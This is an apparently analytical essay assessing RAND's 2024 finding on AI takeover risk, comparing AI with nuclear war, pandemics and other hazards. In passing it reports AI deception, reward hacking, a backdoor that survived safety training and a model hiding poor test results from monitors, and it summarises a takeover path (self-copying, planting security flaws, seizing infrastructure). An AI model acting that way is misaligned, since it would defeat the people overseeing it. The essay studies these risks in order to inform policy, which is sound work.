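Researchers still disagree about how much this explains. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) review the debate in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* and think the "mirage" argument is weaker than it seems. The partial-credit measure that Schaeffer and colleagues used counts wrong characters, so if the right answer is 9,724 and the model writes 2,724, only one character counts as wrong, though the answer is off by 7,000. Some jumps in performance also remain under smoother measures. But a study of several thousand models found no sudden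 transition on any of twelve standard tests.

A third study trained more than 200 small models at each size, changing only the random starting point. Near the critical size, some runs learned the task and others failed, and the share that succeeded rose smoothly as the models grew. A single model's ability can therefore jump even when the chance of learning the task changes gradually with size.

The dispute is about whether AI progress is smooth or sudden, and settling it would not show how capable AI will become or when. If progress is smooth, a takeover without any warning becomes less likely, and to that extent the paper supports Kalra and Lathrop. But AI could still gradually pass human ability well within 30 years. *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, an article from Stanford University's institute HAI, has a section headed "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable".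 If that is right, AGI can be forecast, which is hard to reconcile with a chapter that relies on nobody being able to predict the technology.

The footnote therefore leaves the 30-year finding almost without support.

### Does missing evidence make a takeover less likely?

That depends on whether the evidence would have turned up by now if a takeover were coming. Bayes' rule puts this precisely:

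odds after looking = odds before looking × (chance of finding nothing if a takeover is coming ÷ chance of finding nothing if it isn't)

Someone might start out believing there is a 5% chance that an AI takeover is two years away, a figure chosen only for illustration. If it were, there would probably be many visible signs, such as AI systems that run large projects alone and resist correction. If a search had only a 10% chance of finding no signs in that case, and was certain to find none if no takeover was coming, then finding none should cut the 5% to about 0.5%.

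If a takeover were 25 years away, AI in 2024 might still have looked much as it did, so the chance of finding nothing could be 90%. In that case, finding nothing would lower a 5% probability of takeover only to about 4.5%.

So the lack of evidence in 2024 was a good reason not to expect a takeover in 2025 or 2026, but hardly any reason to rule one out for the 2040s. Kalra and Lathrop used the same phrase for all 30 years, though it fits the first few much better than the last 20.

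RAND's literature search also left out conference papers and companies' tests of their own models, where any early signs were most likely to appear.

### Why 30 years and not 100?

Kalra and Lathrop say they make no judgment about the next century because nobody can predict how technology will change or how people will interact with it. That reason also applies to the next 30 years. In 1994, 30 years before the assessment came out, most people had never used the web.

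The report's chapter on AI describes a dispute about whether AI progress will slow. Some researchers expect it to, as inputs run short or bring smaller returns. Others think new methods could keep it going, especially if AI can improve itself. The chapter doesn't take a side, but when AI might surpass people depends heavily on who is right, and so does any judgement about the risk of a takeover by 2054.

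Analysts can sometimes make a firm claim about a deeply uncertain subject, for example when there is a hard physical limit or a necessary step that takes at least 40 years. Kalra and Lathrop identify no such constraint on AI. They could have written just as accurately that no compelling evidence rules out a takeover within 30 years, which would have left Congress with the opposite impression. "Unknown" would have been the better word for both periods.

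The 30-year period probably came from the Act, which calls for estimates of total risk over that time. The report therefore had to address it, but it could have said that the evidence was too limited to judge the risk that far ahead.

### Must a critic describe the exact path?

Kalra and Lathrop ask what a supercapable AI would have to do to count as a global catastrophic risk, and what would happen in the real world as a result. They answer neither question, and present both as a difficulty for people who worry about takeover.

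Others have made the same complaint, including some who take the danger seriously. Chin finds that experts' warnings of extinction are mostly "comparatively vague", and that the literature lacks step-by-step accounts of how AI systems could get from their current abilities to a catastrophe. Chin responded by starting to map such pathways.

A common reply is that nobody can predict the moves of something cleverer than themselves. A beginner who plays a chess grandmaster can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will do it. But the beginner's confidence comes from the grandmaster's record of beating people, and AI has no such record against humanity. The analogy therefore shows only that the danger could exist even if nobody can identify a path to takeover.

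A critic should be able to describe at least one plausible path to a takeover, so that others can test the steps. Bengio and colleagues had described one by the time RAND published. In their account, an AI system with goals its makers didn't intend could win people's trust, acquire money, influence decision-makers and form alliances with people and other AI systems. To avoid being switched off, it could copy itself across servers around the world, as computer worms do. Because AI already writes much of the world's code, it could plant security flaws and later use them to take control of the systems behind communications, banking, supply chains and the armed forces. In an open conflict, it could use weapons, including biological ones.

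That path has many steps, and each could fail. But it describes what the AI would do in enough detail for an expert on banking or computer security to identify the weakest steps. RAND's teams wrote similar storylines for the other hazards, and Kalra and Lathrop wrote one for AI and nuclear war. They could have written one for takeover, marked its weakest steps, and let readers judge.

The Bengio paper also makes it hard to accept that the scenarios belonged to "philosophical AI circles". Most of the 25 people who signed it are computer scientists, and the journal *Science* published it in May 2024. Philosophers work on the scenarios too. Hawthorne and his co-authors, for instance, analyse a two-premise argument that AI systems threaten humanity. Two of the paper's signatories, Ashwin Acharya and Jan Brauner, gave RAND as an affiliation, and RAND posted a summary on its website, *Managing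 Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), five months before the assessment appeared. People at RAND evidently knew of the paper, though that doesn't make it RAND's official view. In the next part of their chapter, Kalra and Lathrop mention that hundreds of AI experts and other notable figures had called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

But Bengio and colleagues don't provide compelling evidence of a takeover. They mostly argue from mechanisms and report no experiments of their own. They write that nobody knows how long the missing capabilities will take to develop, though they want people to take seriously the possibility of very powerful general AI "within the current decade or the next". They also concede that researchers don't agree on exactly how the extreme risks would arise.

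### The best defence of the finding

A government can't plan for every hazard people can imagine. If a coherent story were enough to put a hazard on the list, officials would have no way to choose between a machine takeover and an alien invasion. An assessment that reports only what the evidence supports limits the hazards they have to consider. Congress seemed to want this too, since the Act requires estimates for individual threats only where those estimates are feasible and credible.

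FEMA also has limited money and attention, and if it directs them to the wrong threats, people will die in ordinary hurricanes. If it raises the alarm over a speculative danger, people may not listen when it warns of a real one.

This is a good argument for caution about the conclusion, but not for calling the whole subject a thought exercise. Nobody had seen an AI seize power, but researchers had seen some of the components, and Kalra and Lathrop describe several of them a few pages earlier. The robot hand learned to fool its evaluator, and safety training failed to remove a hidden bad behaviour from language models. Both are experimental results, and both bear on the reasons people give for thinking that advanced AI would be hard to control. A review of the evidence could have gone through the steps of a takeover and reported which ones had experimental support, which had none, and what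 result would change the conclusion.

Governments don't always wait for compelling evidence before they act. Bengio and colleagues argue that the costs of being unprepared "far outweigh those of premature preparation". They don't calculate this, and it surely depends on the preparation. Paying a few dozen experts to test new AI models is cheap enough to be worthwhile even if the risk is small, but halting AI development would need a much stronger justification.

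### RAND's 2025 study of extinction

In May 2025, about six months after the assessment, RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon. Lathrop had co-written the assessment's chapter on AI, and Moon had co-written its chapter on nuclear war. The three researchers tried to work out what an AI would have to do to cause human extinction, a question the assessment had left open.

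Vermeer describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Their reasoning for the hypothesis was that humans are too numerous, adaptable and widely spread for AI to wipe out. They asked only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they didn't count disasters that left survivors.

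They looked at three methods:

- **Nuclear weapons.** The world has more than 12,000 warheads. Even if AI launched them all, the team thought some people would probably survive. The fires would make less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland.
- **Pathogens.** A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably be made almost 100% lethal. The hard part would be reaching communities that cut themselves off.
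- **Greenhouse gases.** Ordinary climate change wouldn't kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic that people make in a year, could leave nowhere habitable.

The results were less comforting than the publicity suggested. In the report, quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team couldn't determine whether pathogens were likely to cause extinction and wrote that they "cannot rule out the possibility". In greenhouse gases, they found "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though they weren't sure what AI would contribute. A hostile actor might also combine methods, such as by using nuclear weapons against the survivors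 of a pandemic.

They concluded that extinction wasn't plausible in any of the three cases unless someone or something was trying to cause it. An AI would need to have extinction as an objective, control key physical systems, persuade or deceive people for long enough, and be able to keep running after its human maintainers had died. Vermeer thinks it plausible that developers could create an AI with all of these, "perhaps even unintentionally". He opposes shutting down AI development because people value its benefits too much to give them up for an uncertain danger, but he writes that it is "not absurd" to say AI could kill everyone one day.

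The 2025 team went beyond "thought exercises" by treating the matter as a hypothesis that calculations could weaken, and for one method the calculations did weaken it. The later publication doesn't strictly contradict the earlier one, since it gives no date or probability, but it does show that RAND could work on the questions Kalra and Lathrop had left open.

### Taking control without killing everyone

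The extinction study has a narrower subject than takeover. In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such dangers, argues that the RAND team overlooked the main threat, which is that an AI could take control without first killing everyone. Conquerors seldom kill everybody. In 1940, German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. An AI that had gained control in a similar way could then take as long as it needed to pursue any goal, including human extinction.

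Readers who commented on the article defended RAND. One pointed out that the team had deliberately limited its scope to methods that could kill everyone, and another that even a very clever AI would have limited tools. Both points are reasonable. The Rotterdam comparison also overlooks that the Dutch surrendered to an army that could occupy their country, while an AI would need people or machines to enforce its orders.

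The Observatory is right about the larger point, though, which becomes clear if RAND's four conditions for extinction are applied to takeover:

| Condition for extinction | Would a takeover need it? |
|---|---|
| An objective of causing extinction | No. Any goal that led the AI to resist human control could be enough |
| Control over key physical systems | To some extent, unless people operated them on its behalf |
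| Ability to run without human maintainers | No. People could go on maintaining it, willingly or under threat |
| Ability to persuade or deceive people | Yes for a sudden takeover, less so if people hand over control freely |

Two of the four requirements for extinction don't apply to a takeover, and they are probably the hardest two to meet. The 2025 study's finding that AI would struggle to kill everyone is therefore no evidence that it would struggle to take control, and doesn't support the 30-year finding. The Act's narrow definition of existential risk makes the difference between extinction and takeover easy to miss.

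### Rehearsing a loss of control

By the time the extinction study came out, another part of RAND was already running exercises on what the government would do if it lost control of AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), which Vermeer co-wrote, describes four sessions that began in spring 2025. Participants, including current and former officials, played members of the National Security Council advising the President.

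In the first half, a cyberattack hits vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, investigators trace it to uncontrolled AI agents that are spreading through the world's computer systems and have begun taking over factories. The agents don't communicate, and their motives are unknown.

The participants found that their response depended almost entirely on working out who was behind the attack. They would treat an attack by China as an act of war, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they would need China's help within days to lock down networks. They couldn't do both. Many also thought an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible once it had spread so far.

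The designers of the exercise wrote the loss of control into the script, so it isn't a forecast. The players' alarm shows that the United States is unprepared for such an event, but not that one is coming. Some of the RAND donors who helped pay for the work, such as Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, are well known for their concern about AI risk, although RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings.

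Kalra and Lathrop found no compelling evidence of an AI takeover within 30 years. Smith and colleagues agree with them that it is unclear how a loss of control would happen, but concluded that the possible scale made it "worth addressing". They set their story 12 to 18 months ahead because AI was improving so fast.

Other work at RAND has moved in the same direction. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (March 2026), Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar listed loss of human control as a catastrophic harm, alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons, and asked 24 experts how law and policy could reduce such risks. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025), which RAND lists among its staff's outside publications, urges leaders to plan for AI events that could come this decade. None of these publications retracts the 30-year finding, and RAND doesn't require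 its researchers to agree, but the finding can no longer be cited as RAND's settled view of takeover.

### What the newer evidence adds

The evidence since 2024 is mostly about single steps, so each result has to be set against the step it concerns.

Berti and colleagues conclude that as AI systems get better at reasoning on their own, they also develop harmful behaviours such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing what the developers wanted). The studies they review also found that training a model on one narrow task, or on slightly contaminated data, can make it misbehave in unrelated ways, which could give it bad goals that nobody chose. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra could hide deliberately poor test results from its monitors.

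These results show that models can mislead the people who supervise them, but not that any model has the goal of gaining power or would keep up a deception for months outside a laboratory. Researchers often had to instruct or train the models to behave badly.

AI has also become much better at breaking into computer systems, as the hacking cases of 2025 and 2026 showed. Finding and exploiting unknown flaws without guidance is one of the abilities that the path described by Bengio and colleagues depends on. In the known cases, however, the AI worked for people who chose the targets. Breaking into a network is also easier than keeping control of it while its owners try to take it back.

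The need to act in the physical world is still the biggest obstacle to an AI takeover, though that obstacle may be shrinking. In a paper on robotics, RAND warned that if robots become common, millions of them might be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". Nothing in that warning suggests that AI could yet run power stations and chip factories without people. But a takeover in which people kept those facilities running wouldn't need robots.

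Both groups in the forecasting tournament underestimated the speed of AI progress. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI had also begun to speed up its own development before RAND published its report, since developers were using it for programming, data collection and chip design. These facts make it more plausible that very capable AI will arrive within 30 years. But we can't tell from them whether people would lose control of it, because a very capable system might also be obedient.

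Some people closest to the technology have become more alarmed. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10%. A respondent quoted by the Imagining the Digital Future Center expects AI to surpass people in roughly five years unless something changes, and thinks disempowerment or extinction, sudden or gradual, could be more likely than not. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher and company founder, however, considers any such number a wild guess and thinks catastrophe is much less likely than nuclear war, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). These are informed opinions from people who have seen much the same results.

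The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Axios also cites, found that existing systems can't cause a loss of control. This agrees with RAND about the present, but Kalra and Lathrop's claim covers 30 years, 28 of which are still to come.

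## How does AI compare with the other five hazards in the report?

Of the six hazards, AI has the thinnest evidence. RAND gives no figure for its likelihood and rates the risk as increasing, though it is less certain about the trend in some passages of the report. Willis and colleagues don't rank the hazards, so this doesn't make AI the greatest or smallest danger. The table summarizes their findings.

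| Hazard | Worst consequence | Likelihood | Quality of evidence | Next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Makes other catastrophes worse; people may lose control of their affairs | "Deeply uncertain" | Little data, little rigorous modelling | Increasing |
| Nuclear war | Hundreds of millions killed directly, billions indirectly; possible extinction | From negligible to over 80% this century | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so | Increasing |
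| Severe pandemics | Mass death and illness | No figure | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for accidents and engineered diseases | Increasing |
| Climate change | Deaths and damage to ecosystems | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | Good for near-term temperatures, weaker for later decades and tipping points | Increasing |
| Asteroids and comets | Global destruction; possible extinction | A 3 km object about every 10 million years | Geological record and astronomical observations | Constant or decreasing |
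| Supervolcanoes | Damage to nature and ecosystems | A supereruption about every 15,000 years | Clear that they happen; timing, place and global effects less certain | Constant |

### What the likelihood figures measure

Congress asked about the next 30 years. If a supereruption occurs once every 15,000 years, the chance of one in that period is about 0.2%. The chance of a 3 km asteroid or comet striking Earth is about one in 330,000. Martin Hellman's estimate of a 1% annual chance of nuclear war implies a 26% chance over the 30 years, and his range implies 9% to 60%. Even at his lowest estimate, nuclear war is more than 40 times as likely as a supereruption.

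RAND's summary gives no probability for AI or pandemics, and for nuclear war it only reports how widely other people's estimates vary. The top of that range is over 80%, while the highest figure in the nuclear chapter's table of forecasts is 54%. In their final chapter, Willis and colleagues write that the evidence is good enough to call large impacts and supereruptions very unlikely, but that deep uncertainty prevents a reliable assessment of AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

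The figures also describe different kinds of event. The 15,000 years is the average time between supereruptions, not between collapses of civilisation caused by them, and the climate figure is the chance of reaching a certain temperature. For AI, RAND considered the likelihood of the catastrophe itself, which is harder to estimate because it depends on everything that happens after the first event. Doing the same for volcanoes would have required estimating the chance that harvests and governments fail after an eruption, so that row would have been uncertain too. RAND could instead have reported forecasts of when AGI will arrive, which would have been more comparable to its volcano figure.

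Baum (2020), in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, found that the probability of a global catastrophe is linked to its severity, so an estimate of one has to account for the other. RAND's chapters don't share a threshold for severity, and the AI chapter doesn't set one. The climate chapter, as quoted in The Honest Broker, borrows a definition of catastrophe as the death of 25% of the population, or about 2 billion people. RAND finds no published study suggesting that climate change could cause a single event on that scale. But a United Nations paper that RAND discusses elsewhere sets the threshold at 10 million deaths, which climate change might well reach.

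### The chart of evidence and geographic extent

Willis and colleagues also plot thirteen examples of the hazards on a chart in both the summary and the final chapter. The horizontal axis runs from regional to global consequences. The vertical axis shows the quality of the evidence, with the hazards RAND understands least at the top.

AI appears twice in the chart, as "unaligned AGI" and as "AI's effects on existing risks". In the text, RAND associates AI, extreme climate change and intentional pandemics with the top of the chart, and puts the risks from AGI on the global side. According to a note, the placement and size of the ovals are qualitative, so the distances between them aren't exact.

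The chart is meant to help officials decide what kind of planning is possible. RAND thinks FEMA and other agencies could begin to organise useful responses to hazards in the bottom left corner, where the evidence is good and the damage is limited. These hazards include small asteroids and hurricanes made stronger by climate change. Hazards towards the bottom right, such as large asteroids, are understood well enough for planning but need international cooperation. For AI and the other hazards at the top, RAND wants planners to work with a wide range of scenarios instead.

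This is a sensible way to sort work, but oddly, the hazards ready for ordinary planning hardly count as global catastrophes, even though Congress had asked about events that could set back civilisation worldwide. RAND describes these hazards' consequences as "relatively limited in the context of global catastrophe", and one of its examples is the blast from an asteroid between 50 and 140 metres across.

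A high position for AI on the chart means only that RAND knows little about it, because the chart doesn't show likelihood or the number of deaths. Readers could easily misread the position as a judgement that AI is the worst danger, or as a reason to ignore AI.

RAND also divides the hazards unevenly. Asteroids and comets get four ovals, three of them for different sizes of asteroid. A single oval covers all of AI's effects on other hazards, including a false nuclear alarm, a designed virus and an attack on a power grid, although the evidence for these differs a lot. The AI chapter cites an analysis of the cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid, so a regional blackout caused with AI's help is not very hard to understand. RAND could have given such a blackout its own oval near the bottom left, as something FEMA could plan for now.

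The other AI oval, for unaligned AGI, is hard to reconcile with the AI chapter. Kalra and Lathrop call takeover scenarios "thought exercises", but the final chapter puts unaligned AGI on the same chart as global nuclear war. It says there is "serious debate" about whether and when AGI might threaten humans, and adds that AI could "in the longer term, pose entirely unique new risks", which goes beyond amplifying existing ones. A member of Congress would probably take AGI more seriously after reading only the final chapter than after reading only the AI chapter.

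### Is the risk from AI increasing?

Willis and colleagues answer this in at least six places:

| Part of the report | Risk from AI over the next decade |
|---|---|
| Summary | Hard to determine "the extent or magnitude of changes in risk" |
| AI chapter, overview table | "Will continue to grow" |
| AI chapter, text | "Might increase" |
| Final chapter, first mention | Hard to determine "anticipated changes in risk with any confidence" |
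| Final chapter, table of trends | "Increasing" |
| Final chapter, later text | Trend "suggests increased risk", but its pace and limits are deeply uncertain |

Most of these statements are consistent with each other if RAND means that the risk is rising by an unknown amount. The summary supports this reading. It calls the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes constant or falling, and says the risk from "the remaining threats and hazards", which include AI, appears to be increasing. It then adds that the size of the change for AI is hard to determine.

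The final chapter's first mention of AI conflicts with the table of trends on the same page. In the text, RAND writes that the hazard is increasing for "three others" and puts AI in a separate sentence about changes that nobody can determine with confidence, which makes even the direction uncertain. The table lists AI as "Increasing". According to the text that introduces the table, "Uncertain" was one of the four available ratings, but none of the six hazards received it.

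For pandemics, RAND separates the hazard from the risk that remains after people respond to it. It expects the hazard to grow because biotechnology is making weapons easier to create and people are traveling more, but it is unsure how much the overall risk is increasing, because vaccines and detection are also improving. The table still lists pandemics as "Increasing", so it seems to record the hazard more than the remaining risk. On that reading, AI itself is becoming more dangerous, and nobody knows whether safety work will keep up.

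It is also most defensible to say that the risks "might increase", rather than that they "will continue to grow". The AI chapter's overview table attributes the growth in risk to greater capability and wider use, but these aren't sufficient by themselves. Air travel has grown enormously since the 1970s while deaths in crashes have fallen, because safety improved faster than traffic grew. Kalra and Lathrop accept the general point in their text, where they say that the size of any increase in risk depends on how much society prioritises testing, regulation and other safety measures.

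Events since 2024 support the more alarming wording, at least for the hazard. AI developers have raised their ratings of how much their models could help hackers, and have become less sure that the models couldn't help people make biological weapons.

### Extinction by nuclear war and by AI

The nuclear chapter includes a kind of calculation that the AI chapter lacks. Geist and Moon compare what it would take to kill everyone with what nuclear weapons could do, and argue on that basis that nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction.

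The first comparison concerns soot. Burning cities could send soot high into the atmosphere, where it would block sunlight and ruin harvests, an effect known as nuclear winter. Geist and Moon imagine an attack on every city with at least 10 million people, using 50 weapons of 15 kilotons on each. The world had 31 such cities in 2016, and each might produce up to 5.22 million tonnes of soot:

31 × 5.22 million ≈ 162 million tonnes

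The asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs put between 750 million and 2,500 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, at least four and a half times the 162 million tonnes. The 162 million figure also depends on nearly all the soot rising that far. If only 6% did, as another study suggests, the total would be under 10 million tonnes.

A ground explosion with one megaton of fission yield would spread lethal fallout over about 2,500 square kilometres, so it would take about 60,000 such explosions to cover all the land on Earth. The world's nuclear stockpile peaked at roughly 70,000 warheads in the late 1980s, but most were far smaller than a megaton. Even if lethal fallout covered all land, people in good shelters could survive.

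These calculations are useful partly because readers can find their weak points. For example, Geist and Moon grant in a footnote that soot could reach the level needed for extinction if an attack struck every city with more than 1 million people and every worst-case assumption held. They consider it implausible that all those cities would burn so badly, but a critic could dispute that judgment.

After all this, Geist and Moon still warn that "important scientific uncertainties remain" before anyone can dismiss nuclear war as an existential risk. Kalra and Lathrop are more dismissive of the risk from AI, though they did no calculation for it. The difference is probably because separate teams wrote the chapters and nuclear weapons have been studied for decades, but it means the two chapters applied different standards.

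In the summary's table of findings, Willis and colleagues write that ecological damage from nuclear war "could result in human extinction", but they omit the nuclear chapter's judgment that this is unlikely. The row for AI doesn't mention extinction. Anyone who read only the summary would conclude that nuclear war is the greater extinction risk, although both groups in the forecasting tournament thought AI was.

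RAND's later study of extinction applied similar arithmetic to AI. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that the team distrusted forecasts of AI extinction as a guide to policy. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* argues that "number crunching would do little to either prove or disprove" a scenario in which AI takes control by manipulating people. That is fair for loss of control, which has no measurable quantity comparable to tonnes of soot. But extinction requires some physical means of killing people, and researchers can estimate how much of it would be enough.

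Geist and Moon think nuclear weapons could cause extinction only if someone designed and used them for that purpose. They cite the strategist Herman Kahn, who thought such a "doomsday machine" was physically possible, and a 1954 proposal for a 10,000-megaton bomb, a few hundred of which might be enough. Their conclusion is reassuring only if nobody wants to build such a weapon. A hostile AI is one of the few actors that might, but neither the nuclear chapter nor the AI chapter discusses this possibility.

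### How readers ranked the hazards

Soon after the report came out, Roger Pielke Jr. used the Act's definitions to rank the six hazards in a table captioned "What to fear for the future of humanity". The table appears in the copy of his article from The Honest Broker that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, posted on 13 November 2024. The ranking is his reading of the report, not a RAND finding.

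Pielke called the report "well done", but discussed only climate change in detail. He stressed that RAND does not identify climate change as an existential risk, and he did not want concern about it to overshadow dangers that are existential. He also contrasted the report with the government's National Climate Assessment, which he thought political appointees and activists had influenced too heavily. He used RAND's comparison of hazards to argue about climate policy, so his article is little help in judging whether RAND assessed AI correctly.

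One of Pielke's general points does bear on AI. In a paper he later quoted in The Honest Broker, he argued that experts concentrate on familiar disasters, such as earthquakes, and know too little about emergent and extraordinary ones. RAND's chart could reinforce that habit because it directs ordinary planning towards the hazards that people already understand, though RAND also recommends research on the others.

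Specialists in existential risk seem to have published little about the comparison itself. The Existential Risk Observatory was responding to RAND's 2025 study, and its main complaint was that counting deaths misses loss of control. That complaint applies less to the 2024 assessment, which lists disempowerment among AI's worst consequences. Vermeer, who works at RAND, writes in Scientific American that pandemics and nuclear war are "real, tangible concerns, more so than AI doom". This was his personal view, and his team's results for pathogens and greenhouse gases were less reassuring than that.

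*Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 academic review, also covers AI alongside nuclear weapons, engineered biology and climate change, and gives experts' judgements of likelihood where they exist.

### Does one format make unlike risks look comparable?

RAND had compared different kinds of hazards before. In 2016, a DHS policy office asked it to identify the greatest natural and man-made risks to homeland security, and RAND (2018) published a method for doing so, with summary sheets. That project was meant to help DHS set priorities, while the 2024 assessment aims more loosely to show how the hazards differ. Willis and colleagues treat each of the six hazards as a case study and ask the same questions about all of them.

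Baum and Barrett, who founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, argue for studying all global catastrophic risks together so that researchers can address overarching questions about the risks and how to reduce them. A stockpile of food, for example, would help after either a nuclear war or a supereruption, and separate studies of the six hazards might each undervalue it. RAND makes a similar case for measures that work against several hazards. The report's final chapter also considers how one disaster could lead to another, as when a pandemic weakens governments and makes war more likely.

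The format works less well when people compare rows as though each column contained the same kind of fact. A bigger problem is that the rows overlap. If AI's main danger is that it amplifies nuclear war and pandemics, then part of the risk in those rows is also AI risk. It makes little sense to ask whether AI or nuclear war is worse when some nuclear wars would happen because of AI. A planner needs to compare the world with AI to the world without it.

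Even rough numbers would help with that. For example, if AI raised Hellman's 1% yearly chance of nuclear war by a tenth, it would add 0.1 percentage points, about 15 times the yearly chance of a supereruption. On Hellman's lowest figure, the same proportional increase would still add more than four times that chance. AI might instead make nuclear war less likely, and a nuclear war and a supereruption wouldn't do the same damage. But even a small amplification could matter, since AI would only have to raise the yearly chance of nuclear war from 1% to 1.0067% to add as much yearly risk as supervolcanoes do.

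## What did the report advise about AI, and what did it leave blank?

Willis and colleagues listed several ways to prevent an AI catastrophe, including pausing AI development. They listed no way to limit the damage from one, and they marked response and recovery "not applicable" because they thought the possible paths to catastrophe were too uncertain. That is a serious gap in an assessment that Congress ordered partly to help emergency planners. Other RAND publications have since begun to fill it, and one of the AI chapter's authors co-wrote one of them.

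### Four ways to reduce a risk

RAND sorted its options with a framework from the risk researcher M. Granger Morgan. People can make a hazard less likely, interrupt the process by which it causes harm, make the harm less severe, or get better at responding and recovering. Willis and colleagues illustrate this with solar storms, which can damage electric grids. Here is their example beside their entries for AI:

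| Way to reduce the risk | Solar storms | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the likelihood | Use energy sources other than electricity | Develop safe, secure and trustworthy AI; pause development until safety protocols exist |
| Disrupt the mechanisms | Shield electronics; power down the grid automatically on warning | Assess the risk in each context; keep humans overseeing high-risk decisions; monitor systems after release; keep the ability to modify them or roll them back |
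| Reduce the severity | Keep spare transformers; build small local grids | (blank) |
| Enhance response and recovery | Store food and supplies; fund recovery operations | "Not applicable" |

AI is the only one of the six hazards with nothing in the last two rows.

### The options for prevention

Kalra and Lathrop divide prevention into developing AI safely and using it safely. For development, they start from a framework by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which lists the qualities of trustworthy AI, such as reliability, security, transparency and fairness. A program that sorts job applications needs these qualities too, so the list isn't specific to catastrophes. Kalra and Lathrop also mention controls on who can get the specialised chips that large models need. These controls are aimed more directly at the most powerful systems.

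*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* raises the concern that companies won't have enough reason to be careful with AI. It quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who describes a prisoner serving too long a sentence because of a mistake in a complicated risk score, while the company that sold the score loses nothing. The problem would be much worse in a catastrophe, since no company could pay for the damage.

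For safe use, Kalra and Lathrop recommend assessing the risk in each setting, especially nuclear weapons, critical infrastructure and biotechnology, and keeping human judgement there. They also want people to monitor AI systems after release and roll them back if something goes wrong, but they admit that nobody has settled how to monitor them. They don't discuss the limits of rollback. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one the public has already downloaded. Withdrawing a model also wouldn't get rid of a virus somebody had designed with it.

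RAND lists a pause on "AI development" as an option in its tables but not among its five recommendations, so it did not advise Congress to pause AI. The chapter's text describes a narrower pause on training more powerful systems and attributes the idea to people who find current safety methods inadequate. Willis and colleagues don't specify which protocols would end a pause, who would approve them, or how to get other countries to stop as well.

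The final chapter of Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment states that technical and logistical options exist for every hazard "except for the catastrophic and existential risk from AI". This seems inconsistent with the AI chapter, which refers to "countless technical mitigations", including cybersecurity and new methods of training and testing. Perhaps the claim refers to practical measures, such as the report's examples of warnings and evacuations. If so, it only repeats that the report had listed no such measures for AI.

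### What became of the policies

The AI chapter relied heavily on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The order required NIST to write guidance and work towards standards, and required several departments to assess the dangers of AI to critical sectors. It also required developers to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, less than three months after RAND published the assessment. NIST's framework is older than the order and outlasted it, but is voluntary for companies.

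CNAS (2025), a security think tank in Washington, describes the Trump administration as favouring innovation over restrictive regulation. It argues that the government still needs to assess the risks and prepare for them.

Kalra and Lathrop called the European Union's AI Act "proposed", though it had been in force since 1 August 2024. The Act requires human oversight and monitoring after sale for systems it classes as high-risk, including some in critical infrastructure. These requirements are similar to those in the second row of RAND's table. An amendment postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

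The chapter also cites the Bletchley Declaration, which countries issued at the first AI Safety Summit in 2023. The declaration was not binding, but the summit led to the International AI Safety Report, a regular scientific review that governments now use.

California, New York and the EU now require companies to report AI incidents, according to The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit. These requirements partly replace the federal duty to share test results, although incident reports come later than pre-release tests.

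### What experts thought of legal measures

Romanosky and colleagues studied which laws and policies might give AI developers reasons to prevent a catastrophe. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their views after seeing how the group answered. The 24 US-based participants rated 11 categories of measures over three rounds in January and February 2025.

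The participants were unsure whether most of the categories were desirable or feasible, and by the end they had become more sceptical that most of them were feasible. They considered incentives to find and disclose risks and voluntary safety standards the most promising, and mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors the least. They also thought comprehensive federal measures were unlikely within five to ten years.

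Another group of experts had been much keener on audits. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a survey published a month before the Delphi study began, 62% to 87% of experts, depending on the type of risk, agreed that independent audits of models before release would be effective. Almost all (98%) thought such audits were technically feasible.

The two results are compatible if the experts were judging different things. For example, an auditor may be able to test a model well even if Congress will never require the test. The Delphi participants also answered in the weeks around the change of president and the end of Biden's order, which may help explain their growing doubts about feasibility. Because the study had only 24 participants, it is modest evidence about what was politically possible in early 2025, and weaker evidence about which measures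 would work.

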